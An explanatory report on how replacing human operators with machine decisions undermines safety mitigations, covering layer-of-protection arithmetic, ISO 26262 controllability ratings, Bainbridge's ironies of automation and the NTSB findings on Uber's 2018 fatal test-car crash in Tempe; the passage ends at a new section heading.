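# How machine decision-making weakens safety measures built around human operators

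## What a safety mitigation is and what changes when a machine decides

A flashing light beside a school crossing protects a child only if the driver of an approaching car sees it, knows what it means and stops. The light cannot physically stop the car, so a town that installs one relies on drivers as much as on the bulb and the wiring.

Safety engineers call such a light a mitigation, which is anything people put in place to make a hazard less likely or to reduce the harm from it. It can be a device, a sign, a rule, a check or a task that somebody has to carry out. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as a car moving towards a child whom its driver has not seen. *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and safety as freedom from unacceptable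 risk. The word "unacceptable" matters because no system is free of risk.

An operator is the person who controls or supervises a system while it runs, such as a driver, pilot, nurse or doctor. Machines now make many decisions that operators used to make. Machine decisions here include those based on fixed rules that a programmer wrote and those based on machine learning, in which developers train a program on examples instead of writing the rule themselves. When the decision moves from the driver to the car, the light at the crossing usually stays in place and keeps flashing. Whether it still protects anyone depends on whether the car responds to it as the driver did, which nobody had to consider when the town installed the light.

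A mitigation can depend on a surprising number of things. Elliott (2024), a system engineer and barrister, gives the example of the alarm button that many frail people wear. For the button to bring help, its battery must be fresh, the house must have mains electricity for the dialling unit, the telephone line must work, the care organisation's office must have power, the carer's mobile phone must work, the roads must be passable and the carer must be able to buy fuel. The manufacturer is responsible for the button, and Elliott argues that somebody should be responsible for the whole rescue. The example also shows how easily the human part is overlooked. The rescue also needs a carer who hears the phone, understands that the call is urgent and sets off, but Elliott's list leaves this out.

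### The jobs that people do inside a mitigation

It helps to break up what the person contributes. Six jobs cover most of it.

| Job | In transport | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A cyclist hears a lorry's reversing alarm | A nurse hears a monitor's alarm from down the corridor |
| Interpret | A pilot works out which fault lies behind a warning light | A doctor recognises a rash and a wheeze as a reaction to a drug |
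| Decide | A ship's captain stays in port after a gale warning | A surgeon postpones an operation because of a blood test |
| Act | A driver brakes at a red light | A nurse gives the antidote for an overdose |
| Check another's work | A second pilot compares the altitude that the first has set with the controller's instruction | A pharmacist reads a doctor's prescription before dispensing it |
| Stop the operation | A guard holds a train at the platform because a door has not closed | A theatre nurse halts the closing of a wound because a swab is missing |

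A driver at a crossing gets through the first four in a second or two and probably wouldn't describe them as separate. The written rule usually states only one ("stop when the light flashes") and omits the noticing and interpreting, since any licensed driver can do them. Checking and stopping, by contrast, matter only when someone or something else has already gone wrong, so they can lapse for a long time before anyone finds out.

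People also respond to situations that no list of their tasks covers. If the bulb at the crossing has failed, a driver who sees children at the kerb may well slow down anyway. McDermid and colleagues distinguish robustness, a system's ability to cope with events its designers foresaw, from resilience, its ability to absorb events nobody could foresee. They attribute much of this resilience to people, because people can often adapt to circumstances nobody planned for.

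Human operators are also fallible. Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, cite British government figures in which human error is by far the largest contributor to fatal road accidents, while the environment accounts for 8% and vehicle defects for 2%. These figures are a serious argument for automation, but they are an incomplete measure of what drivers contribute to safety. Accident records count the times a driver failed at one of the six jobs and omit the collisions that drivers prevented, so they leave open how much protection is lost when the driver is removed. Engineers who want to rely on a person have to estimate how often that person will fail, sometimes as an explicit number. McDermid and colleagues include human oversight among the useful safety measures but add that it does not work in every scenario.

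### How a machine gets from a signal to an action

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe a machine that operates without human control as a cycle of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. These verbs name stages of computation and don't imply that the machine has a mind.

In the first step, sensors measure the surroundings. A barometer, for example, measures air pressure. In the second, software uses the measurement to calculate something more useful, such as altitude from air pressure, after correcting for air temperature and for areas of high and low pressure. The measured and calculated properties together form the world model, the machine's internal picture of its surroundings. In the third step, the software uses the world model to select a course of action, and in the fourth, the machine carries it out. The action changes the surroundings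 or the machine's place in them, the sensors measure the changed scene, and the cycle starts again.

In the crossing example, the cycle starts when a camera records a flashing patch of red. Software has to classify the patch as a warning light, rather than a brake light or a shop sign, and connect it with the crossing. Only then can a rule or a trained program select braking. A driver does roughly the same things, but for the machine somebody had to specify, build and test each step. If the light never enters the world model, working brakes and a sound rule about crossings will not help the child.

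The cycle separates two faults that look alike to a bystander. A sensible rule can produce a dangerous action because the world model is wrong, or a bad rule can produce one even when the world model is right. McDermid and colleagues recommend a separate safety analysis for each fault. The second analysis assumes a perfect world model to isolate bad decisions.

Machine learning makes the first fault harder to rule out. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid and colleagues illustrate this with two frames of video. An algorithm might give an object in the first frame an 83% probability of being a pedestrian. In the next frame, which a person could not tell apart from the first, it might give the same object a 26% probability of being a pedestrian and a 67% probability of being a road sign. The numbers are invented and don't measure how often this happens, but the example shows why a designer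 cannot treat "the car has seen the pedestrian" as a settled fact, as they would with an attentive driver.

### Goals that nobody states in full

The 2024 article emphasizes a different difficulty, which is that machines lack the contextual understanding that people have learned. People are good at pursuing goals that are only partly stated. A driver told to go from York to London will "fill in" the rest by keeping off the pavement, letting ambulances through and slowing down near schools. No one gives these instructions, because drivers have learned the context from growing up among people and roads. When a machine drives, that context has to come from somewhere else. McDermid and colleagues consider this the most fundamental challenge in showing that such machines are safe.

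Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they write in its specification. They trace the gap to the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. For example, people intend a self-driving car to avoid pedestrians. Engineers can specify that the car should recognise pedestrians in images, predict where they will walk and steer or brake if the paths cross, but each of these requirements leaves some cases out.

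The argument seems hard to dispute for software with fixed rules, which has no rule about the crossing light unless somebody wrote one. It is less clear-cut for trained systems, because a program that has learned from a very large amount of human driving may reproduce much of what drivers fill in without being told. But nobody has written down what the program learned, and the 2024 article notes that machine learning means developers do not define the objectives directly. The task is then to show that the program has learned the missing instructions, including those that rarely come up, rather than to write them.

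### Closed track and open street

The Docklands Light Railway in London runs without drivers, and McDermid and colleagues cite it as an example of a kind of automation with a good safety record. They point to the physical barriers that control people's access to the tracks and the signalling system that controls the movement of the trains. On an unfenced line, a driver has to watch for people on the rails and judge what they will do next. Barriers remove most of that work. Automation succeeded on the Docklands line partly because engineers had removed the need for several human jobs, so they did not have to reproduce them in software.

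A car on an open street has no such help. Children, cyclists, delivery vans and roadworks share the space, and signs, lights, gestures and habits meant for human drivers do much to keep them apart. Responsibility is also more scattered. Engineering X, an international collaboration on engineering safety, observes that a city metro may be complex, but its boundaries and who is responsible for its safety are fairly clear. It contrasts this with systems that grew without a plan, in which no central authority is responsible for the whole. Street traffic is somewhere between the two. Burton and McDermid also warn against drawing a sharp line between controlled and open settings. They describe a spectrum, and the part of it that can be managed grows as engineering improves.

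A system's operating domain is the set of conditions for which engineers designed it and showed it to be safe. For a car, these might be certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather, and for a hospital program, certain kinds of patient. A machine that is safe in one setting may not be safe in another. The 2024 article gives the example of a humanoid robot, for which the hazards on a factory floor differ from those in a retirement home. A safety case, the structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, therefore always refers to a stated use in a stated setting.

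A machine will eventually end up outside its domain, for example when rain gets heavier or a police officer closes the road. It then needs a fallback, meaning whatever it does, or whoever takes over, when normal operation cannot continue. Traditionally, the fallback is a person. McDermid and colleagues argue that designers have to plan for safety outside the domain wherever handing control back to a human would be impracticable or unethical. They also suspect that cars that share control with a driver may be riskier than fully self-driving cars, because supervising a machine and taking over from it are both hard.

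### The York framework

Accidents usually have a longer history than one machine taking over one person's job, and *Safer Complex Systems* provides terms for describing that history. The University of York team wrote it for Engineering X, which the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation set up together. It traces how the causes of complexity in a system lead to consequences and then to systemic failures, which are failures of the whole system that need not begin with a broken part. Two kinds of control can interrupt this sequence. Design-time controls, such as hazard analysis, come before a system enters service, and operation-time controls, such as monitoring and emergency rehearsals, come afterwards. Other factors, including scientific uncertainty and casual labour, make everything harder to manage.

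Safety mitigations operate at three layers. Governance covers laws, regulators and standards. Management covers the organisations that design, run and maintain the system. The task and technical layer covers the equipment and the work of the people who use it.

On some British motorways, a red X above a lane means that drivers must leave that lane. Burton and colleagues compared this rule with the regulations then being prepared for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane while the person at the wheel does something else. The regulations did not address the red X or require the car to be able to change lanes. Each set of rules made sense by itself, but together they allowed a car to continue under a sign meant to keep traffic away from, say, a broken-down vehicle. They also left it unclear who would be liable. Human drivers who saw such a car pass the X might react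 unpredictably.

Burton and colleagues suggest writing the sign into the cars' specification, which is a design-time control. They also suggest an operation-time control, letting the motorway's own equipment direct the cars electronically, but point out that a security weakness in the shared connection could make many cars fail together.

The framework is meant to describe systems, with no claim that it can predict accidents. It was drawn from case studies, workshops and the literature, and its list of systemic failures is expected to change more than any other part. That list is still the most useful part for this report, because four of its entries are mismatches between people and machines.

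- A model mismatch arises when the machine's world model differs from the one that its operators hold or its designers assumed, as at Warsaw, where pilots had landed an Airbus A320 in bad weather but the aircraft's logic still treated it as flying and held back the ground-braking systems for about ten seconds.
- A decision mismatch is a decision that rests on the available data and is unsafe given a fuller understanding of the context.
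- An authority mismatch leaves people responsible for an action that the design of the system prevents them from carrying out, as when pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override its flight-control software.
- An accountability mismatch exists where the law allows no one who designed or ran the system to be held to account for its failure.

These mismatches also occur when people make the decisions. McDermid and colleagues illustrate the decision mismatch with a death from sepsis in a Galway hospital, where the delay in recognising the illness came from clinical judgement. They also concede that some model mismatch is always present, because every picture of the world is incomplete and slightly out of date. They use the term for gaps large enough to affect safety.

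They tentatively divide those gaps into three kinds. The world model may leave out something that a safe decision requires, as it would if a car's developers had never included crossing lights among the objects it can detect. It may lag too far behind, so that the car detects the light too late to stop. Or it may conflict with the picture held by an operator or another machine, and the two can then make incompatible decisions about the same stretch of road.

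## How safety calculations count on a human operator

When engineers calculate the risk of an accident at a chemical plant or fuel depot, they include an estimate of how often the operator will fail, alongside the failure rates of valves and sensors. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes figures for this estimate in *Control systems*, its guidance for sites that handle dangerous substances. The guidance counts an operator who must act to prevent an accident as part of the safety system. For a well-designed plant, engineers typically assume the operator will fail to take the right action 1 time in 10. They may claim 1 in 100 at best, if the designers have taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and managers keep reviewing them.

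The figure of one failure in ten covers noticing, interpreting, deciding and acting, all in time. A mistake in any of these counts as a failure, so the figure is less harsh for a trained person than it may look.

### Multiplying the layers

An invented example shows how much the operator is worth. Suppose that a fuel tank would overflow about once a year if nothing intervened. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. An alarm sounds and an operator should close the inlet valve, but fails to do so 1 time in 10. If the fuel keeps rising, a separate device shuts off the flow, and it fails 1 time in 100. An accident happens only when both fail:

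1 demand a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents a year

That is an average of one accident every thousand years. If the company removes the operator and changes nothing else, the figure becomes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 accidents a year, or one every hundred years. The shut-off device works as well as before and would pass the same inspection, but an accident is now ten times as likely.

Engineers call this layer of protection analysis, and they call each barrier a layer. The Process Safety Leadership Group set out rules for it in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), after about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield depot in England and the vapour exploded. A layer counts only if it is effective, independent of the other layers and open to audit. To be effective, it needs some means of detecting the danger, working out what to do and doing it. An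 alarm only detects the danger, so it isn't a layer by itself. Once the operator has gone, engineers have to leave the alarm out of the calculation too, even if it still sounds.

The operator also needs enough time. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding whether to credit an alarm with the usual tenfold reduction in risk, based partly on how long a person needs to decide and then act. Assumptions about how people will respond can be badly wrong, as Boeing's were about 737 MAX pilots. A company that wants to claim more than a tenfold reduction for an alarm and its operator faces stricter rules. In that case, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes the two together as a safety instrumented system, a category that also includes automatic shut-off devices.

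A company might instead replace the operator with software that reads the fuel level and closes the valve. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* limits the credit for automatic protection that does not meet the process industry's safety standard to a factor of ten, the same credit the typical operator received. The swap can therefore leave the calculated risk unchanged, but only if the software is independent of everything else in the calculation.

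### When layers fail together

Multiplying the failure rates of two layers assumes that one layer's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. In another invented example, two layers each fail 1 time in 10. If they are independent, both fail 1 time in 100 (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that 20% of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a power cut that disables both. The shared cause defeats the pair 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of the time. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own 0.08 of the time, and those failures coincide 0.08² = 0.0064 of the time. Together:

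0.1 × 0.2 + 0.08² = 0.0264

The two layers are about 2.6 times as likely to fail together as the simple multiplication suggested, although neither has become less reliable. Engineers call an event that defeats several layers at once a common-cause failure. Such events account for about three quarters of the total probability here, so improving the layers individually does little good. If engineers halved each layer's independent failures, from 0.08 to 0.04, the total would fall only to 0.0216. If they left each layer's overall failure rate at 1 in 10 but halved the shared portion, the total would fall to 0.0181.

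The most common-sense way to add a layer of protection is to have somebody check, but whether that helps depends on what the checker looks at. Suppose the gauge in a fuel tank sticks at half full. The control software keeps pumping, and an alarm wired to the same gauge stays silent. The operator sees a half-full tank on the screen and has no reason to object, and neither does a supervisor who checks the operator by looking at the same screen. The tank overflows even though everyone is awake and competent. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* therefore does not allow engineers to count an alarm as protection against the failure of the gauge that triggers it. In the simplest form of the analysis, two layers that share a sensor, a valve or a person count as one.

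The same reasoning applies to records. A person who checks a machine's output against the record it used can catch a mistake in the machine's working but will miss a mistake in the record itself. A remote supervisor who sees only a display of a car's world model will not see a pedestrian the software has left out. To catch the error, the checker needs a source of information that the error has not affected. At the fuel depot, a worker can discover that the gauge has stuck by taking a dip, which means lowering a measuring tape or rod into the tank.

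People sometimes provide that separate source without anyone planning it. A worker who walks past an overflowing tank may smell petrol, whatever the gauge reads. Engineers would not normally count a chance discovery like this, and the fuel storage guidance excludes occasional, informal checks from the calculation. Removing the worker still removes the chance of such a discovery. But two layers can also depend on the same person. If an operator forgets to stop the filling, engineers may not be able to count on that operator to answer the alarm that follows.

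HSE recommends physical separation, independent power supplies and different technologies as defences against common-cause failure. These are harder to achieve when a company replaces several people with one program. Copies of the same software will usually make the same mistake when they receive the same input, whereas two tired operators may not.

### The driver's part in ISO 26262

Car engineers count on a person too, although the number is harder to spot. ISO 26262 is the international standard for protecting people from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. For each hazardous event that a fault could cause, engineers make three ratings, which *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out as follows:

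- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0, for a driving situation that almost never occurs, to E4, for one that occurs very frequently.
- Controllability runs from C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control. It measures whether an average driver, in a fit condition and with ordinary training, could avoid the harm.

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, from A to D, with D requiring the strictest engineering. A convenient way to find the level is to add the three numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. For a fault that could kill someone (S3) in a situation that arises very frequently (E4), the level then depends only on how likely the driver is to be able to prevent the harm.

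| Can the driver avoid the harm? | Sum | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1: simply controllable | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| C2: normally controllable | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
| C3: difficult or impossible to control | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

A manufacturer can therefore meet requirements two levels less strict for a fault that a driver can easily deal with. This is reasonable as long as there is a driver. If nobody is there to control the car, the same fault moves from B to D, even though the part and its failure rate are unchanged.

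*On the Application of ISO 26262* says this shift starts at automation level 3, on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, the car drives itself in some conditions and a person takes over on request. From that level up, controllability "will generally rise to C3", because the person in the car may be unable to control it at all. According to EE World Online's *What are ASILs and how do they work*, the rating is always C3 if there is no human driver.

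This matters most when a manufacturer reuses a part from an ordinary car in an automated one. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives the failure of a front or rear camera as an example of a level B fault, and predicts that automation will move some systems to higher levels as drivers become less available to help. Cameras might be among them, because a driver can turn round and look when a parking camera fails, but a car that steers by its cameras loses some of the information it needs.

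Assigning C3 everywhere is cautious, but some engineers think it stretches a rating that was meant to describe drivers. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that the definitions assume an attentive driver and cannot apply directly at levels 4 and 5, where the car needs no driver. It proposes replacing the driver's reaction with "transferability", the system's ability to fall back on something else, and adding "predictability", the ability of people outside the car to anticipate what it will do. Predictability has some basis in current practice. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* counts action by other road users towards controllability, such as a pedestrian jumping clear, as well as action by the driver.

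The proposal would include the fallback in the risk rating, so engineers would have to examine it. It would also let them set a lower safety requirement for one piece of software because another backs it up. That seems justified only where the two are independent, since a fallback that needs the failed camera is as useless as an alarm wired to the stuck gauge.

### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 add

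ISO 26262 addresses faults, but even a car built entirely to its level D can hit someone without any part failing. The camera may work and the computer may run the program correctly, yet the program may be unable to recognise a person pushing a bicycle in low sun. In an ordinary car, the driver watches the road and deals with such cases.

ISO 21448 (2022), the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers this gap for road vehicles. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), it addresses the risks that arise when a system operates as intended but meets situations beyond its capabilities, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. One such misuse is a supervising driver looking away from the road, as happened before a test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. A designer who relies on a supervising driver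 therefore has to consider the driver's inattention as well as the camera's limits.

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, including driverless cars. Its third edition came out in 2023. It centers on a safety case for the whole product. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) cite it as an approach that sets objectives without prescribing exactly how a developer must show that the product meets them. This suits new technology, which has no settled list of tests yet, but the evaluation then depends heavily on the quality of the argument in the safety case.

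Bloomfield and colleagues recommend including "defeaters" in such arguments, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. If a developer claims that remote staff will resolve any situation the car cannot handle, the defeaters might include a lost phone connection, fifty cars needing help at once, and video that omits what the car's cameras missed. The developer then has to answer each one with evidence or give up the claim. A controllability rating of C1 also rests on a claim about a person, but a reviewer has much less to challenge in the rating itself.

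### Bainbridge's ironies

The calculations above treat the operator's failure rate as constant, whatever the machine does. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial control rooms, gave strong reasons to doubt this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who regard operators as unreliable will automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks that "the designer cannot think how to automate". The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, chiefly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and long inactivity makes people bad at both.

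Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Employers sometimes try to enforce attention by making operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without taking in what they are. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Companies also ask operators to confirm that a computer is deciding correctly, even though they installed it because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person. At best, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable.

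Taking over is harder still. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. The skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, whereas someone called on in an emergency has to act without that knowledge. Operators are called on when something has gone wrong, possibly after the automatic controls have hidden a fault by compensating for it, so they need more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

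In the fuel tank example, automation can reduce the number of demands while making the operator fail more often when needed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that automation halves the demands to one every two years, but the out-of-practice operator now fails half the time instead of 1 time in 10. With the same shut-off device, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025 accidents a year, two and a half times the original 0.001. If automation instead cuts the demands to one in ten years, the result is 0.0005, half the original. Bainbridge's short paper draws on laboratory studies and industrial experience, but she did not measure how much operators' failure rates rise, so her argument doesn't settle which of these will happen. It does show that an engineer cannot keep using the old failure rate of 1 in 10 after changing the operator's job.

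Later experience with automated vehicles suggests the same. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) report in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* that, according to a group of specialists, operators often have too little time to react when a machine hands over control. Participants in earlier workshops in the series concluded that the usual levels of automation oversimplify the human role, since an operator may have fewer tasks but have to pay much more attention to those that remain. These conclusions are expert judgements rather than measured failure rates.

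Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, she thought the machine should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot do that, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. She thought failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. She also concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

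### People as a cause of accidents

Operators prevent accidents, but they also start many of them. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* lists possible causes of an overflow, including workers miscalculating the space left in a tank, sending fuel to the wrong tank or failing to stop the pump. Engineers estimate how often such errors happen by multiplying the number of times people do the task in a year by the probability of an error each time. If workers fill the invented tank 100 times a year and make a dangerous error 1 time in 100, they produce one demand a year, which is the figure used at the start of the first example.

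If software does the filling, software failures replace those human errors. For an ordinary control system, one that does not meet the process industry's safety standard, the fuel storage guidance does not let engineers claim a rate below 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 over a year of continuous running. If the shut-off device still fails 1 time in 100, the result is about 0.0009 accidents a year with no operator, slightly better than the original 0.001. The original figure may also have been too low. If the worker who made the filling error also had to answer the alarm, engineers might have to remove the tenfold reduction credited to the operator, which would raise the figure for the tank run by people to 0.01 accidents a year.

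The gain depends on the shut-off device being fully separate from the new software. It also does not cover demands that come from elsewhere, such as a refinery that keeps pumping after the depot has asked it to stop, and the operator no longer protects against those. Automation does not remove all human error either. Bainbridge pointed out that designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble in operation. A designer's error may affect every tank that runs the same program, rather than the single filling affected by a worker's slip.

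Sometimes the better comparison is between a person alone and a person with a machine. Bainbridge cited a study by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single, simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where the task was more complex. A related study found that pilots in an emergency planned more when the autopilot was flying, apparently because it freed them to think.

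Thieme and colleagues note that it takes an enormous number of miles to test whether automated cars harm fewer people overall than human drivers do. One alternative is to compare the car's behaviour with a human driver's, as UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping does with its model of a competent and careful driver. Engineers can test against such a model much sooner, but drivers differ greatly by age, experience and country, so someone still has to decide which driver the car should match.

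## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018: emergency braking and the supervising driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system, hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set conditions. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency.

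The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigates transport accidents to find their causes, without assigning legal blame. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings, which give the times of most events to within a tenth of a second.

The car carried eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and none of them failed. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

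### The last six seconds

The software predicted an object's path from its class and recent positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions. If it could not classify an object, it treated the object as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
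|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternated between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
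| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ended; alert sounded and a gradual slowdown began |

Herzberg was walking across the road throughout. Each time the software reclassified her, it had no earlier positions to calculate her speed from, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough for positions to accumulate, the software predicted that she would travel along the road like other traffic and pass beside the car. Both predictions were wrong, and neither triggered braking.

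Even a correct label might not have been enough. Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian. Uber knew about this hazard and relied on its operators to deal with it. It trained them to watch for people crossing this way, and they told investigators that they routinely encountered such crossings.

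Machine learning systems can be expected to make some classification errors. Discarding an object's history after each error was a separate design choice. Uber reversed it after the crash, so that a wrong label no longer erased earlier sensor measurements.

The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact, slightly before the system first detected Herzberg. She looked up with about one second left and began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

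### Emergency braking that waited for the operator

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly predicted a collision, although it still misclassified Herzberg. The car's response then depended on rules Uber had written for emergencies.

The rules limited the car's automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, which could build up no faster than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required harder or more sudden braking, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and searched for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during this second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

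If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the one-second delay, the software would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe, although a slower impact is much less likely to kill.

Uber told investigators it wanted to prevent false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for something that was not there. This concern was reasonable, because a car that stops without cause may be hit from behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of these, if any, followed unnecessary braking.

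Rough arithmetic suggests that the software's braking limits mattered more than the one-second delay, which has attracted much of the attention. At the maximum rate of increase, 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach its own limit of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. If the software had started braking immediately but kept to both limits, the car would probably still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

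The car could brake harder than its software allowed. Tests at the site measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g. At that rate, the car would stop from 43 mph in about 21 metres, and it had about 22 metres left. This calculation ignores the time the brakes need to build pressure, so it doesn't show that the car would have stopped, but full braking could have made the impact far slower.

Uber later removed the delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could increase, and allowed the car to brake even when a collision was unavoidable. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

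### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted safety system, City Safety, which warns the driver of an approaching collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. The version in this car could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's software took control.

Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons for this. The radars in the two systems used the same frequencies, so each might misinterpret the other's signals. The brakes also had no way to prioritize one system over the other if both sent commands.

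Volvo later simulated what City Safety would have done in Tempe if the operator had not reacted. Its engineers tried 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, based on the video of the crash. In the simulation, the system recognised from 50 metres away that she was on a collision course. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed her in 17 of the 20, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

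These results come from the manufacturer, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which City Safety was meant to help with pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, recreated the crash on a closed track with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the Volvo system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

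Switching off City Safety did not break any federal safety standard, because none required automatic emergency braking. The decision was harder to justify because Uber's replacement software braked less forcefully and did not try to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash. Although an advanced computer had replaced a standard safety feature, the test car offered less protection in this respect than an ordinary XC90.

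Uber also resolved the technical conflict after the crash by moving its radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo to decide which braking commands should take priority. When testing resumed in December 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death, the two systems were running together.

### The operator's attention

With City Safety off and Uber's own emergency braking restricted, the operator was the main protection against a collision. Uber required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and hold her foot over the brake pedal. She also had to report unusual events on a tablet. Company rules prohibited using a phone.

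The NTSB used video from a camera inside the car to measure where the supervising driver looked. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the previous lap, on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

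The driver told investigators that her own phone was in her bag and that she had been using the tablet. The tablet's records showed no activity, while a video service's records showed her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

At a random moment of this trip, there was about a one in three chance that the operator was looking down, whereas engineers usually assume that a process operator fails 1 time in 10. This shows how far a real supervisor can fall short of the one a designer has in mind, although one person's behaviour on one evening can't establish a general failure rate.

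An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react. The road straightened 3.9 seconds before the impact, when Herzberg was about 74 metres ahead and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond. Police later tested visibility at the same time of night and could see an officer standing near the kerb from 194 metres away. The driver in that test was moving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the result is better evidence of how well the street was lit than of how quickly a surprised driver would react.

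The operator chose to watch a programme at the wheel, but the NTSB described the long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it rarely fails. Research cited in the NTSB's report found that people are worse at detecting failures in more reliable systems, which fits Bainbridge's argument about the limits of human monitoring. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

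Some evidence also suggests that the driver was not just a passive victim of boredom. She took out the phone and put it in the console about 15 minutes before the drive began, so the monotony of that trip cannot explain why she put it there. Many safe trips may have persuaded her that she could get away with using it. Either way, an employer that relies on someone to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should expect some employees to stop watching.

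### The empty passenger seat and the unwatched video

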